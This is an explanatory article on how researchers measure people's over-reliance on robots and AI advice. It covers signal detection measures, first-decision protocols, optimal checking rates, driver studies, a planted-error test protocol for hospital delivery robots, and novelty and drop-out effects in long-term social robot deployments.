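In a hypothetical test, a sorting robot recommends keeping or discarding each of 100 apples. It gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Anna follows 76 of the right recommendations and 18 of the wrong ones, while Ben follows 72 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones.

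| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Advice followed, of 100 | 94 | 76 |
| Over-reliance rate | 90% | 20% |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 10% |
| Apples sorted correctly | 78 | 88 |

Anna treats right and wrong advice almost the same, and she sorts two fewer apples correctly than if she had always obeyed the robot. A log that counted only accepted advice would still make her look like the better user.

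However, high compliance isn't necessarily a sign of over-reliance. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people who complied more with an automated aid also made safer manoeuvres, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.48 in the two groups. The aid was useful, so following it was mostly the right choice.

### Discrimination and willingness to follow

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell right advice from wrong from how willing they are to follow advice at all. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it by treating right advice followed as a hit and wrong advice followed as a false alarm. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the standard formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are:

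d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. Anna's hit rate is 0.95 and her false-alarm rate is 0.90, so her d′ is 1.64 − 1.28, or about 0.36, and her c is about −1.46. Ben's hit rate is 0.90 and his false-alarm rate is 0.20, so his d′ is about 2.12 and his c is about −0.22.

The measure d′ is how much more believable right advice seems to a person than wrong advice, on average, in standard deviations. The difference is about two standard deviations for Ben but only about a third of one for Anna, so she can barely tell right advice from wrong. The criterion, c, is how believable advice has to be before a person follows it. Zero is neutral, a negative value means a tendency to follow advice, and a positive value means a tendency to reject it. Both people tend to follow the robot, Ben slightly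 and Anna strongly.

The distinction matters when a company chooses a remedy. A poster meant to make workers more sceptical would mainly change c. If it moved Anna to a neutral criterion without improving her d′, she would follow about 57% of the right advice and 43% of the wrong advice. Her over-reliance rate would fall by more than half, but she would sort about 57 apples correctly instead of 78. She needs help recognising the robot's mistakes, such as a clearer view of the bruise it missed.

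People can be poor at telling good advice from bad without relying on it too much. Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people's first judgement differed from the software's, they adopted its advice in 34% of cases where the advice was right and kept their own answer in 80% of cases where it was wrong. Those averages imply a d′ of about 0.43, which is poor discrimination much like Anna's, and a c of about +0.63, which is a bias towards ignoring the advice.

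### Recording a first decision

If d′ is calculated from all the advice, a worker can score highly without using any of it. A worker who sorts 90% of apples correctly and never looks at the robot will agree with 90% of its right recommendations and 10% of its wrong ones. His d′ is 2.56, which is higher than Ben's.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that people who accept a machine's advice may already have held the same view. To address this, they have people decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise. This has become the usual procedure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used such a sequence.

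The simplest measure this allows is the switch rate, the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. For numerical answers, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a man guesses that a crate weighs 10 kg, the robot says 20 kg and he settles on 16 kg, the weight he gives the robot's advice is 0.6. Neither measure shows whether he was right to change his estimate. If the crate actually weighs 12 kg, the ideal weight on the advice would have been 0.2.

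Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only cases where a person's first answer differs from the advice, and split them by which was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person adopts the advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person rejects the advice.

Suppose Anna was initially right about 48 of the 80 apples the robot got right and 12 of the 20 it got wrong. Ben was initially right about 60 of the 80 and 17 of the 20. Neither changes an answer that matches the robot's.

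| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed, of 100 | 38 | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 88% (28 of 32) | 60% (12 of 20) |
| Relative self-reliance | 17% (2 of 12) | 94% (16 of 17) |

Anna abandoned a right answer for the robot's wrong one 10 times. In the other 8 cases in which she followed wrong advice, she had already made the same mistake herself, so they aren't over-reliance under the strict definition. Ben had a different problem. He rejected the robot's advice in 8 of the 20 cases in which it could have corrected him, which wasn't visible in his overall figures.

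Schemmer and colleagues had about 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39% (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance hardly changed (72% and 69%). The highlighting seems to have helped people accept correct advice without making them more likely to accept wrong advice, though the gain was only just significant.

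Other explanations involve a trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples made people more likely to accept right advice than explanations without them, but less likely to resist wrong advice. The first result alone would have looked like an improvement. A combined score can mislead in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points, yet people overrode wrong advice no more often with them (37.7%) than without (40.0%).

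### What each kind of mistake costs

All these rates are based on hindsight, which can be unfair. Suppose the robot is right about 80% of apples, Anna is right about 60%, and she can't tell from an apple which of them is mistaken. Her best policy is to follow the robot every time, but that would give her an over-reliance rate of 100%.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the machine's answer. They then calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do, first with a free choice and then when forced to accept advice as often as the person did. The difference between those two results is the loss from relying too much or too little. The difference between the second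 result and the person's actual performance is the loss from accepting the wrong pieces of advice.

Suppose that a careful look at each apple would always reveal who was right.

| Apples sorted correctly | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 92 | 97 |
| Best possible at the person's own reliance level | 86 | 90 |
| Actual result | 78 | 88 |

Anna loses 6 apples by accepting too much advice and 8 by accepting it on the wrong apples. Ben loses 7 by accepting too little advice and 2 by accepting it on the wrong apples. To make studies comparable, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most a person could gain over the better of two simple policies, always following the robot or always following their own judgement. For both workers the better policy is following the robot, which sorts 80 apples correctly, so Anna's losses become 0.50 and 0.67 and Ben's become 0.41 and 0.12.

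The hard part in a real study is estimating what an ideal decision-maker could have known. Assuming every error was detectable, as in the example, gives an upper limit. Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases and finding the best response to each group.

Their reanalysis of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law-school admission questions reached a different diagnosis. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations failed to help because people over-relied on the software. People did accept more advice than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept advice on, so lowering everybody's trust would have done little good. In another experiment, the software was so much better than the participants that always following it beat nearly every alternative, which made the design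 a poor test of whether people and software do better together.

### Signs that appear while a robot acts

Many robots drive, lift or clean under supervision instead of giving advice that people can accept or reject, so researchers look for signs of over-reliance in the supervisor's behaviour. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) describe nine kinds of behavioural measure. They warn that a busy operator may leave the machine alone for lack of time, and that people depend more on themselves when the stakes are high.

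Checking is the behaviour most directly connected to over-reliance, because a person who never looks can't notice a fault. In some experiments each check takes time, for example 30 seconds, so that participants check out of doubt rather than habit. But people also check when they are bored, and they stop checking when they are tired. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) argues that nobody can pay perfect attention indefinitely. A lapse in the second hour may therefore be weak evidence of what the supervisor thinks of the robot.

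Time to intervene is harder to interpret. People who trust a machine should react more slowly to an alarm because they are unprepared for it, but Kohn and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They also describe a measure in which accepting a recommendation quickly indicates trust. A researcher who records "response time" without specifying which of these was measured could therefore interpret the same number as either high or low trust. A slow reaction may also come from a confusing alarm or a badly placed stop button.

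The override rate is the share of occasions on which people take control. Kohn and colleagues cite work on automated parking in which drivers who distrusted the system intervened more. However, *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, based on interviews with Tesla drivers, lists 35 types of reasons why the driver or the car ends automated driving. Some concern the driver's state or other people's reactions, so a driver may take over from a system she trusts completely because she is embarrassed by how slowly it turns.

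The distance people keep from a robot is weaker evidence of over-reliance. It isn't among the nine measures, and a person may stand close to a robot arm because the aisle is narrow or because they want to see what it is doing. To validate distance as a measure, researchers would have to show that people who stand closer are also more likely to miss a dangerous movement.

Recovery after a fault, meaning how soon people go back to using the robot, isn't on the list either. A quick return can reflect curiosity, as it did for many people who went back to a bad guide in the maze study. It is also reasonable if somebody has repaired the robot. A better test would repair the robot for only half the participants and tell both groups the truth about its condition. If both groups return equally fast, they are probably ignoring that condition.

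None of these signs shows what a person thinks of the robot. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people can both decide to rely on a machine while having very different opinions of it.

### How often a person should check

Checking a machine only rarely can be sensible. Moray and Inagaki (2000), quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, write that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They argue that an operator with other work to do can't watch one machine all the time, so even someone who checks at the best possible rate will miss some faults. Operators are complacent only if they check less often than that.

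The best rate depends on the cost of a check, how often faults occur and how much harm they do until someone notices. Suppose a check costs k minutes of work, faults occur at a rate of λ per hour, and an unnoticed fault costs h minutes of extra work per hour. Someone who checks every T hours spends k/T minutes per hour on checking and finds a fault T/2 hours late on average, which costs another λhT/2. The total is lowest when

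T = √(2k / λh)

Suppose a nurse supervises a robot that collects laundry. A check takes 1 minute, a fault occurs on average once in 50 hours (λ = 0.02), and each hour a fault goes unnoticed adds 4 minutes of work. To minimise the total time spent on checks and extra work, she should check every √(2 / 0.08) = 5 hours. If a new version fails once in 200 hours, the best interval becomes 10 hours. A researcher who saw her checks fall by half might report growing complacency, although she had adjusted correctly to a better robot.

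Researchers can use the same formula to identify real complacency. If the robot starts to carry medicine and a fault does harm equivalent to 400 minutes for each hour it goes unnoticed, she should check the original version every half hour. Checking every five hours would be far too rare, even though that version fails only once in 50 hours. The weakness of this approach is that researchers need a figure for the harm, and people will disagree about how many minutes a wrong dose is equivalent to.

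### Evidence from partly automated cars

Cars provide the best-developed evidence from everyday use. In Level 2 automation, the car steers within its lane and controls its speed and its distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

*Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* summarises earlier findings on drivers who take their hands off the wheel in this mode. Their gaze wanders more, and they look less at the centre of the road and at places where hazards may appear. Drivers who lose track of the situation in this way can perform poorly when the car signals them to take over.

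A poor takeover doesn't necessarily show that a driver relies on the car too much. Even a driver who was watching the road can take over badly after a short time without steering. Steering normally links the eyes and the hands, because drivers look where they want to go. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which automatic steering broke this link. Drivers looked further ahead than in manual driving, yet they drove less steadily after taking over to avoid an obstacle. To separate over-reliance from lack of recent practice, researchers could compare takeovers by drivers who were looking at the hazard with takeovers by drivers who were not.

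Drivers' accounts of their own behaviour conflict. Questionnaire respondents in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* reported that they monitored the car most of the time and seldom did other things. Drivers interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* admitted to working on a laptop, and one to covering 44 miles without looking up. They described this complacency with Tesla's standard Autopilot, but not with FSD Beta, the test version of its more ambitious system. The same paper cites an on-road study by Stapel and colleagues that found no substantial difference in attention between manual and partly automated driving, so the extreme cases may not be typical.

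Direct observation over a longer period should help to settle this. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, followed drivers for six to eight weeks. Drivers used the automation more than 70% of the time on interstate roads, and the car's warnings became more frequent with prolonged use. The rise in warnings fits growing over-reliance, but drivers may also have begun to use the system in places where it worked less well. The researchers had also advised drivers to switch the system on whenever they thought it safe, so the 70% figure doesn't show how much they would have used it without that advice.

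None of these figures is an over-reliance rate, because researchers can't plant steering errors on a public motorway and so rarely know how many faults a driver had the chance to catch. Glances are a sign of risk, but the known errors needed to calculate a rate have to come from a simulator. *Trust in automated vehicles* proposes judging eye tracking and driver actions by the same criteria as questionnaires, including whether they give stable results and measure what they are meant to.

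### Too few errors, too many errors and being watched

Measuring one person's over-reliance requires many wrong recommendations. Even with 20, the 95% interval for Anna's over-reliance rate runs from about 68% to 99%, and Ben's from 6% to 44%. If somebody follows all the right advice or none of the wrong advice, d′ can't be calculated, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. A common remedy, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), is to add 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of trials. A person who receives four wrong recommendations and follows none then gets a false-alarm rate of 0.5/5, or 0.1. If she follows one, the rate rises to 0.3 and her d′ falls by about 0.76. With so few wrong recommendations, researchers should estimate the rate for the whole group rather than rank individuals.

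Adding errors can also make a study underestimate over-reliance on the real product. A robot that fails once in 100 tasks would need 2,000 tasks to produce 20 errors, so researchers make it fail more often. In the hotel-review experiment, the software was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. People who notice such frequent errors will become more careful than they would be with the real product.

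The strength of this effect depends on whether people can recognise the errors. The participants judged only about 55% of reviews correctly on their own and received no feedback during the main task. If their errors and the software's were unrelated, they would have disagreed with software that was 50% accurate about half the time and with software that was 86% accurate about 46% of the time, so they could hardly have noticed the difference. By contrast, a nurse who receives an obviously wrong package half the time would notice at once.

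Recording behaviour can also change it. A driver who sees a camera on the dashboard may look up more often, and asking people for a first decision makes them think before they see the advice. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, which means making people think for themselves before they accept advice, among the interventions that improved appropriate reliance. Asking for a first decision may therefore reduce the over-reliance that a study is meant to measure. One experiment suggests that the effect can be small. Fogliato and colleagues showed people a prediction of whether a defendant would be arrested again. Some saw it alongside the case, and others saw it only after giving a first answer. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the groups.

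### A test protocol

The hospital that wants to know whether nurses would catch a delivery robot's mistakes could proceed as follows.

1. Define an error with a pharmacist, for example a package with the wrong patient's name. Fill the planted packages with something harmless, and have a colleague ready to intercept any that a nurse accepts.
2. Give a separate group of nurses the same packages without the robot. If they miss an error too, accepting it from the robot is not good evidence of over-reliance.
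3. Start with a long run of correct deliveries, then plant one error. Analyse this first error separately, because later ones come after a warning.
4. Ask a random half of the nurses what they expect in the package before the drawer opens. Comparing the two halves shows whether the question itself makes nurses more careful.
5. Record whether each nurse accepts the package, whether she reads the label, how long she takes and how busy the ward is. Work out beforehand how often she ought to check.
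6. Report the over-reliance and under-reliance rates with their margins of error. Where there is a first decision, add relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Calculate d′ and c only if there are enough errors.
7. Ask afterwards what the nurse noticed and whether she suspected a test, starting with an open question. Then explain the planted errors.

With 200 nurses and one planted error each, an over-reliance rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. A smaller hospital could pool its results with those of other hospitals that use the same robot. Reliance may change over weeks of delegation, so a single round of testing measures it only at the stage when the nurses took the test.

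### Detecting over-reliance without waiting for the outcome

Some researchers have recently tried to detect over-reliance while people are still working, so that a system could intervene before a mistake does harm. Most of this work concerns chatbots. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. They logged clicks, scrolling, typing and copying, grouped similar sequences of actions, and compared these groups with how many of the errors ended up in people's final work.

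People with low over-reliance read the task carefully at the start and edited what they pasted. Those with high over-reliance skipped the reading, copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot's answer. Some hesitated and asked a follow-up question, then accepted the error anyway. A researcher who only counted questions would have mistaken this last group for careful checkers.

Because the errors were known, this is stronger evidence than a log from ordinary use. But the patterns may reflect haste as much as misplaced trust, since the researchers set the time limit so that people would need the chatbot to finish. They also warned that anyone who didn't take the tasks seriously might be paid less, which could have made people more careful than they would be at home. Before using such patterns to trigger warnings, a company would have to test them on new people with new tasks.

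The information people check may matter as much as whether they check at all. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the system's explanations reported relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. Researchers studying a robot could likewise log whether a nurse reads its reason for a delivery or opens the prescription. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that little checking combined with high reliance may be a warning sign even when the usual measures look good. This is plausible for a system that has been right so far, because nobody would be checking when it made its first serious error, though researchers still have to work out the optimal rate of checking.

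Over-reliance on companion robots has to be measured differently, because comfort can't be right or wrong in the way a package can. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), on chatbot companions, defines emotional over-reliance by how people rely on a chatbot rather than how much, for example when use becomes compulsive, crowds out other relationships or reduces a person's autonomy. The researchers identify these patterns in conversation transcripts and check them against human judgement. A lonely man who talks to his robot for three hours a day would not count as over-reliant for that reason alone, but he might if he began cancelling his daughter's visits to do it.

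## Repeated sessions and long deployments

A nurse on her first day with a delivery robot may react differently when it brings the wrong package than a nurse who has used it for three months. Most of the experiments described so far tested people who were similarly new to the robot. When responses change later, researchers often attribute the change to the novelty effect, but several other processes occur over the same weeks and can look much like it.

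### Novelty and its rivals

A change in how someone responds to a robot is a novelty effect only if the early response occurred because the robot was new to them. Over the same period, people also learn how to use the robot and find out what it can't do. They may grow to like it simply because they see it often (the mere-exposure effect), and they may get tired of the same jokes.

| Process | Expected pattern |
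|---|---|
| Excitement about something new | Ratings and use start high, then fall and level off |
| Unease about something new | Ratings start low and rise over the first meetings |
| Learning | Mistakes and time per task fall, and ratings of usefulness rise with them |
| Mere exposure | Liking rises slowly, even in people who only see the robot |
| Disappointment | Ratings fall after particular faults, most among people who expected most |
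| Boredom | Interest falls as the content repeats, and more slowly if the content varies |

The shape of a curve seldom identifies the process, because several can operate at once. Suppose excitement adds 1.2 points to a robot's rating on the first day and halves every week. Learning eventually adds 1.0 point, and each week people close a quarter of the remaining gap. After t weeks, the rating is

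4.0 + 1.2 × (1/2)ᵗ + 1.0 × (1 − (3/4)ᵗ)

It starts at 5.2, falls to 4.7 in week 3 and climbs back to almost 5.0 by week 12. A team would report a small decline if it compared the first day with week 12, but a small gain if it started measuring in week 3.

### Robots in homes and schools

In *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2016) placed 70 robots in people's homes for up to six months and collected questionnaires and interviews at six points. Evaluations dropped at first and rose later, which de Graaf and colleagues consider consistent with mere exposure. But fading excitement combined with learning would produce the same curve, and so would dissatisfied users dropping out. One way to tell mere exposure from learning would be to question household members who see the robot every day but never operate it, since mere exposure should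 raise their ratings too.

People also came to base their opinions on different things. Before they adopted the robot, they thought mainly about whether they could manage it, drawing on their experience with other technology. Afterwards, their opinions depended more on its usefulness, social presence and attractiveness, and on how much they enjoyed it. A rating of 5 before adoption may therefore reflect different considerations from a 5 given six months later.

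*Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot* (2024) surveyed 321 children aged eight and nine in six waves while they had a Cozmo toy robot at home for eight weeks. Acceptance decreased over time, most steeply after two to four weeks. The children tended to use the robot for a while and then stop, or to alternate between using it and leaving it alone, and hardly any rejected it outright. The strongest reasons they gave were competition from other toys and a lack of motivation to play with Cozmo, which seems more like fading novelty or boredom than disappointment.

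The researchers also compared the children's reports with observed use. The reports captured the overall pattern well but were less suitable for measuring exactly how much the children used the robot. A company could therefore ask its users to find out when interest drops, but it would need a usage log to learn whether a typical child plays for ten minutes a week or an hour.

The study of adults who warmed to a robot and the study of children who tired of one differ in too many ways to support a contrast between adults and children. A person's evaluation of a robot can also recover while their use of it keeps falling. The retired teacher, for example, is fond of his robot but keeps it in a cupboard. Eight weeks may also have been too short for a recovery to appear.

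Field studies recorded falling use much earlier. *Living with Robots* (Koay, Syrdal and colleagues, 2007) cites a 2004 school trial by Kanda and colleagues, in which robots acted as peer tutors for children, as an example of how quickly novelty can wear off when it is measured by how often people interact with the robot. *Feeding the Coffee Habit* (Lim, Robb and colleagues, 2023) summarises other cases. People interacted less with the robotic dinosaur Pleo over time because it did not meet their initial expectations, so the decline reflected disappointment and not only fading novelty. Children in a classroom lost interest in QRIO, a dancing robot, but towards the end of the study they hugged it and pulled its hand to ask it to go for a walk, which a count of interactions would have missed.

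### When unfamiliarity lowers the first response

*Novelty Knows No Boundaries* (Smedegaard, 2022) draws on curiosity research in which new things arouse both interest and anxiety, depending partly on how much uncertainty a person can tolerate. A first session could therefore overstate one person's lasting trust in a robot and understate another's. Researchers usually worry about overstatement, because they expect novelty to make people too enthusiastic.

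Koay and colleagues found signs that people were more cautious around a robot at first. Twelve staff and students at the University of Hertfordshire spent eight sessions of about an hour with a robot over five weeks. In three of these sessions, the robot drove towards them and they pressed a button when it was close enough. The average distance was 565 mm in the first week, 570 mm in the second and 514 mm in the fifth.

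The second measurement was partly a control for novelty. If the first distance had reflected a brief reaction to something strange, it should have changed by the second meeting, but it didn't. The later change of about five centimetres fits a slower process, such as getting used to the robot or learning that it never bumps into anyone. With 12 people, though, the change fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066).

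The study also suggests that some effects of a robot's design may fade. At a first meeting, 33 people let a mechanical-looking robot come significantly closer than a humanoid one. Among the 12 who continued, this difference was smaller in weeks 2 and 5. Koay and colleagues conclude that it faded as people got used to the robots.

That conclusion is shaky, because a difference of the same size can easily be significant with 33 people but not with 12. Averaged over the three sessions, appearance explained at least as large a share of the variation among the 12 (partial η² = 0.39) as among the 33 (0.28). The researchers would have needed to test whether the difference between the robots changed from week to week.

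A more recent study, *Familiarity Breeds Affinity* (2025), compared employees who had worked near a robot with colleagues who had not. An organisation that runs three university canteens put Pepper, a humanoid robot, in one of them for six weeks. The researchers then invited all of the organisation's employees to rank pictures of ten social robots, including Pepper, and interviewed them about their choices. They concluded that familiarity with Pepper increased employees' affinity for it. Because the researchers invited everyone, employees who had disliked Pepper and avoided it could still take part.

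But nobody assigned the employees to canteens at random, and there was no ranking from before Pepper arrived, so the groups may have differed from the start. People may also simply favour the one picture they recognise. Responses other than liking can change too. *Familiarity Breeds Affinity* cites earlier work suggesting that longer interaction can make a robot seem less human-like, because people notice machine-like details such as having to press a button before they speak.

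### Two coffee robots

Lim and colleagues put a robot barista in the common room of a university department for six weeks. It remembered customers' usual orders, made small talk and served each of them up to one free drink a day. Fifty-three people signed up. The robot asked customers to fill in a questionnaire that included questions about trust after every third drink, but only eight people ever did, so Lim and colleagues could not describe how trust changed.

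Lim and colleagues could compare negative attitudes to robots at the start and the end for the 21 people who completed both surveys. The averages were 2.39 and 2.40 out of 5. They take this to confirm that the questionnaire measures a stable trait. If so, it is poor at detecting novelty effects, since someone's opinion of Alex could change a lot while their view of robots in general stays the same.

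In the comments, six of the 21 wanted less repetition, and one complained that the robot explained every day where to put the loyalty card. This is boredom with the content, which a designer could fix with a few changes to the script. The same person had learned where to stand and how to speak to the robot, so boredom and learning can go together. Five of the 21 mentioned the free coffee as a reason to carry on, so some of the continued use may have had little to do with the robot.

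*RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12 days at the second café, where a robot arm made coffee in a university building while a language model chatted with customers. The café received 148 orders from 108 people, 15 of whom came back. The system answered a median of 6 utterances on first visits and 0.5 on return visits. At first sight, this drop looks like a novelty effect.

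The way the deployment ran probably explains some of that drop. On some days the robot made small talk, and on others it kept to the order, did not start conversations and ignored remarks that did not seem meant for it. All the small-talk days came before the third week. Return visits come later than first visits, so they were more likely to fall on a day when the robot said little. Three regulars also made 22 of the 40 return visits. If they were quiet people, they would pull the median down even if they had been just as quiet on their first day.

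The median was 13.5 orders on small-talk days and 8 on other days. Customers may have preferred a chatty robot, or fewer people may have been curious about it by the third week. Pineda and colleagues present the comparison of first and return visits as descriptive, not causal. To separate novelty from conversational style, a team would have to keep alternating the two styles until the last day and compare each person's later visits with their first.

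### People who leave

Long studies lose participants, and the people who leave are often the least satisfied. Suppose 100 people start using a home robot and rate it 5.0 out of 7 on average. Then 40 of them stop using it and no longer answer the questionnaires.

| | People | First rating | Rating after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 60 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Leave | 40 | 4.4 | 3.0 (never collected) |
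| Everyone | 100 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The researchers would see a rise from 5.0 to 5.5, although the average for the whole group fell to 4.5. They could avoid most of this mistake by comparing the first and final ratings of the 60 people who stayed, which would reduce the apparent gain to 0.1. But this would still leave out the 40 people whose ratings fell by an average of 1.4 points.

Only 21 of the 53 people in the study by Lim's team completed both surveys, and 15 of those 21 (71%) said they would continue to use the robot barista. The figure for the whole sample could be anywhere from 28%, if none of the other 32 would have continued, to 89%, if all of them would have. Some of the 32 may have kept drinking the coffee and only skipped the survey, so there is no good reason to prefer either extreme.

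Statistical methods can fill in the missing ratings, but they usually assume that people who left would have answered like people who stayed and had similar earlier ratings. In the invented example, two people might both give a first rating of 4.4, but only the one who stayed had found a use for the robot. A safer method is to contact a random half of the leavers and ask them one question. If those 20 people give an average rating of 3.0, the researchers can estimate the average for everyone at 4.5, with a margin of error.

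Drop-out can also bias a randomised comparison. Suppose a talkative robot drives away everyone who dislikes chatter, while a quiet one keeps nearly all its users. After three months, the talkative robot may have the higher average rating because only the people who like it are left. Researchers should therefore report how many people stopped using each version, and treat that number as a result. If 40 of 100 people have stopped using a robot, its observed acceptance is 60%, regardless of how the remaining users rate it.

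### Reliance after weeks without a fault

People who check a new robot carefully may stop doing so if it keeps being right. Suppose a nurse begins with no idea how often her delivery robot makes mistakes. After n correct deliveries in a row, a standard estimate for the chance of a mistake on the next one is 1/(n + 2). That is about 8% after 10 deliveries and 0.2% after 500, so it makes sense for her to check less often.

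The estimate can still mislead her. A robot that averages one mistake in 300 deliveries has a 19% chance of completing 500 without any, and a faultless record with laundry is weak evidence of how the robot will handle medicine or behave after a software update. A researcher who tests her in the first week, while she still reads every label, would find no over-reliance, but she may have stopped reading them months later.

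*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that people delegate more to a robot over time. Six blind participants walked through a museum with a suitcase-shaped guide robot in three weekly sessions. When people or objects blocked the way, participants could speak up themselves or press a button to have the robot speak for them. The table shows how often they chose the robot.

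| Participant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0% | 57% | 13% |
| P2 | 83% | 88% | 93% |
| P3 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| P4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| P5 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| P6 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| Average | 48% | 77% | 77% |

A single session would have underestimated how much P5 and P6 came to use this function. P5 said he had grown used to the robot and trusted it more, but P1 said his use jumped in week 2 because the museum was noisy that day and people often couldn't hear him. Some of the rise may therefore reflect the size of the crowd rather than trust.

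Asking people to move was usually sensible, so none of this is evidence of over-reliance. But the robot often mistook queues for crowds. When a queue led to the participant's destination, the right response was to find out what it was and wait. A follow-up study could count how often participants had the robot ask such a queue to step aside, and check whether they did so more in the third week than in the first.

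Experience can also improve people's judgement of a robot. P2 learned that when the robot shuffled backwards and forwards, it was looking for a way round, so she waited instead of stepping in. She learned this by watching the robot struggle, and would not have learned it from weeks of faultless service.

The nearest evidence on long use comes from cars, where warnings to drivers became more frequent over six to eight weeks, though that rise has other possible explanations. A direct test would plant an error at different times for different people. The hospital could randomly assign half of its nurses to receive their only wrong package in week 1 and the other half to receive theirs in week 10. If 30% accepted the wrong package in week 1 and 50% in week 10, the hospital would need about 93 nurses in each group to detect the difference with 80% power.

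### Noise or information?

Smedegaard, a philosopher, objects to treating novelty as something to remove from the data, which is how it has appeared so far. Her paper *Reframing the Role of Novelty within Social HRI* (2019) is subtitled "from Noise to Information". Nash's interview with her, *On the novelty effect in human robot interaction*, explains that she thinks of novelty as projecting what we don't know onto what we already know. For example, someone who greets a humanoid robot and waits for an answer is applying what he knows about people to a machine.

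In the 2022 paper she argues that social robots are radically novel. People meet new cups and chairs all the time without noticing, because they already know what cups and chairs are. In her view, a social robot doesn't fit the basic categories people use to make sense of the world, such as "thing" and "living being", so they have to revise those categories to understand it. If she is right, people's first reactions to a robot are part of what the field should study.

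Part of her argument holds even for readers with no interest in categories. Excitement that raises everyone's rating is not "noise", because a larger sample would not remove it. Whether it is a bias depends on the claim. It distorts a prediction about the sixth month, but if most people will meet a robot only once, as with an evacuation guide, researchers need to know the first response. Koay and colleagues make a similar point about robot receptionists.

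The claim that the novelty is radical needs more evidence. If people had to revise basic categories, their responses to a social robot should take longer to settle than those to an equally unfamiliar machine without a face or voice. Researchers could test this by introducing both machines and tracking people's responses for the same number of weeks. The long studies give some reason to doubt the claim, because Cozmo lost out to other toys, as a new board game might, and 18 of the 21 people in the barista study called the robot a tool to perform tasks. However, those 18 people answered after six weeks, and Smedegaard's account may still be right about the first few minutes.

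Smedegaard counts something as novel only if the person experiences it as unfamiliar, and warns that researchers often confuse novelty with surprise. By this definition, the number of days since delivery is a crude measure of novelty. An engineer may find a humanoid ordinary on the first day, while someone who uses it once a month may still find it strange months later. Researchers could ask people at each session how familiar the robot feels, and check whether trust changes with the answers.

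### How long is long enough?

An easy way to reduce novelty effects is to let people get used to the robot before the measurements start. Hata and colleagues gave participants about half an hour of training in the first week, during which they tried all the functions. This removes some early fumbling, but it may also make participants more competent than buyers who never read the manual. Half an hour is also too short for excitement that lasts a month to wear off.

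Researchers who compare two versions of a robot should test whether the difference changes over time. Suppose a friendlier voice raises trust by 0.6 points on the first day but only 0.1 in week 6. The average effect of 0.35 would not describe either period accurately. The week 6 result should matter more to a company that sells the robot to families, and the first-day result to one that rents it out for trade fairs. Starting participants in different weeks also helps researchers separate the effect of time spent with the robot from the effects of exams, holidays or changes to its software.

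Usage logs avoid the gaps in people's memories, but only if the researchers know who used the robot. RoboCafé identified customers by the email address they typed, and it recognised only 16 of the 40 return visits. One regular came on 12 days and typed different gibberish each time. The researchers had to identify returning customers from video, which takes time and raises questions of consent. A loyalty card like the robot barista's is simpler, although some people used those cards without signing up for the study.

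There is no agreed length for a long-term study, and Hata and colleagues describe the right duration as an open question that depends on the context. If the Cozmo study had stopped after two weeks, it would have missed the steepest drop. In the invented curve at the start of this section, excitement halves every week and falls from 1.2 points to less than 0.1 in four weeks. If it halved every month, the same fall would take four months.

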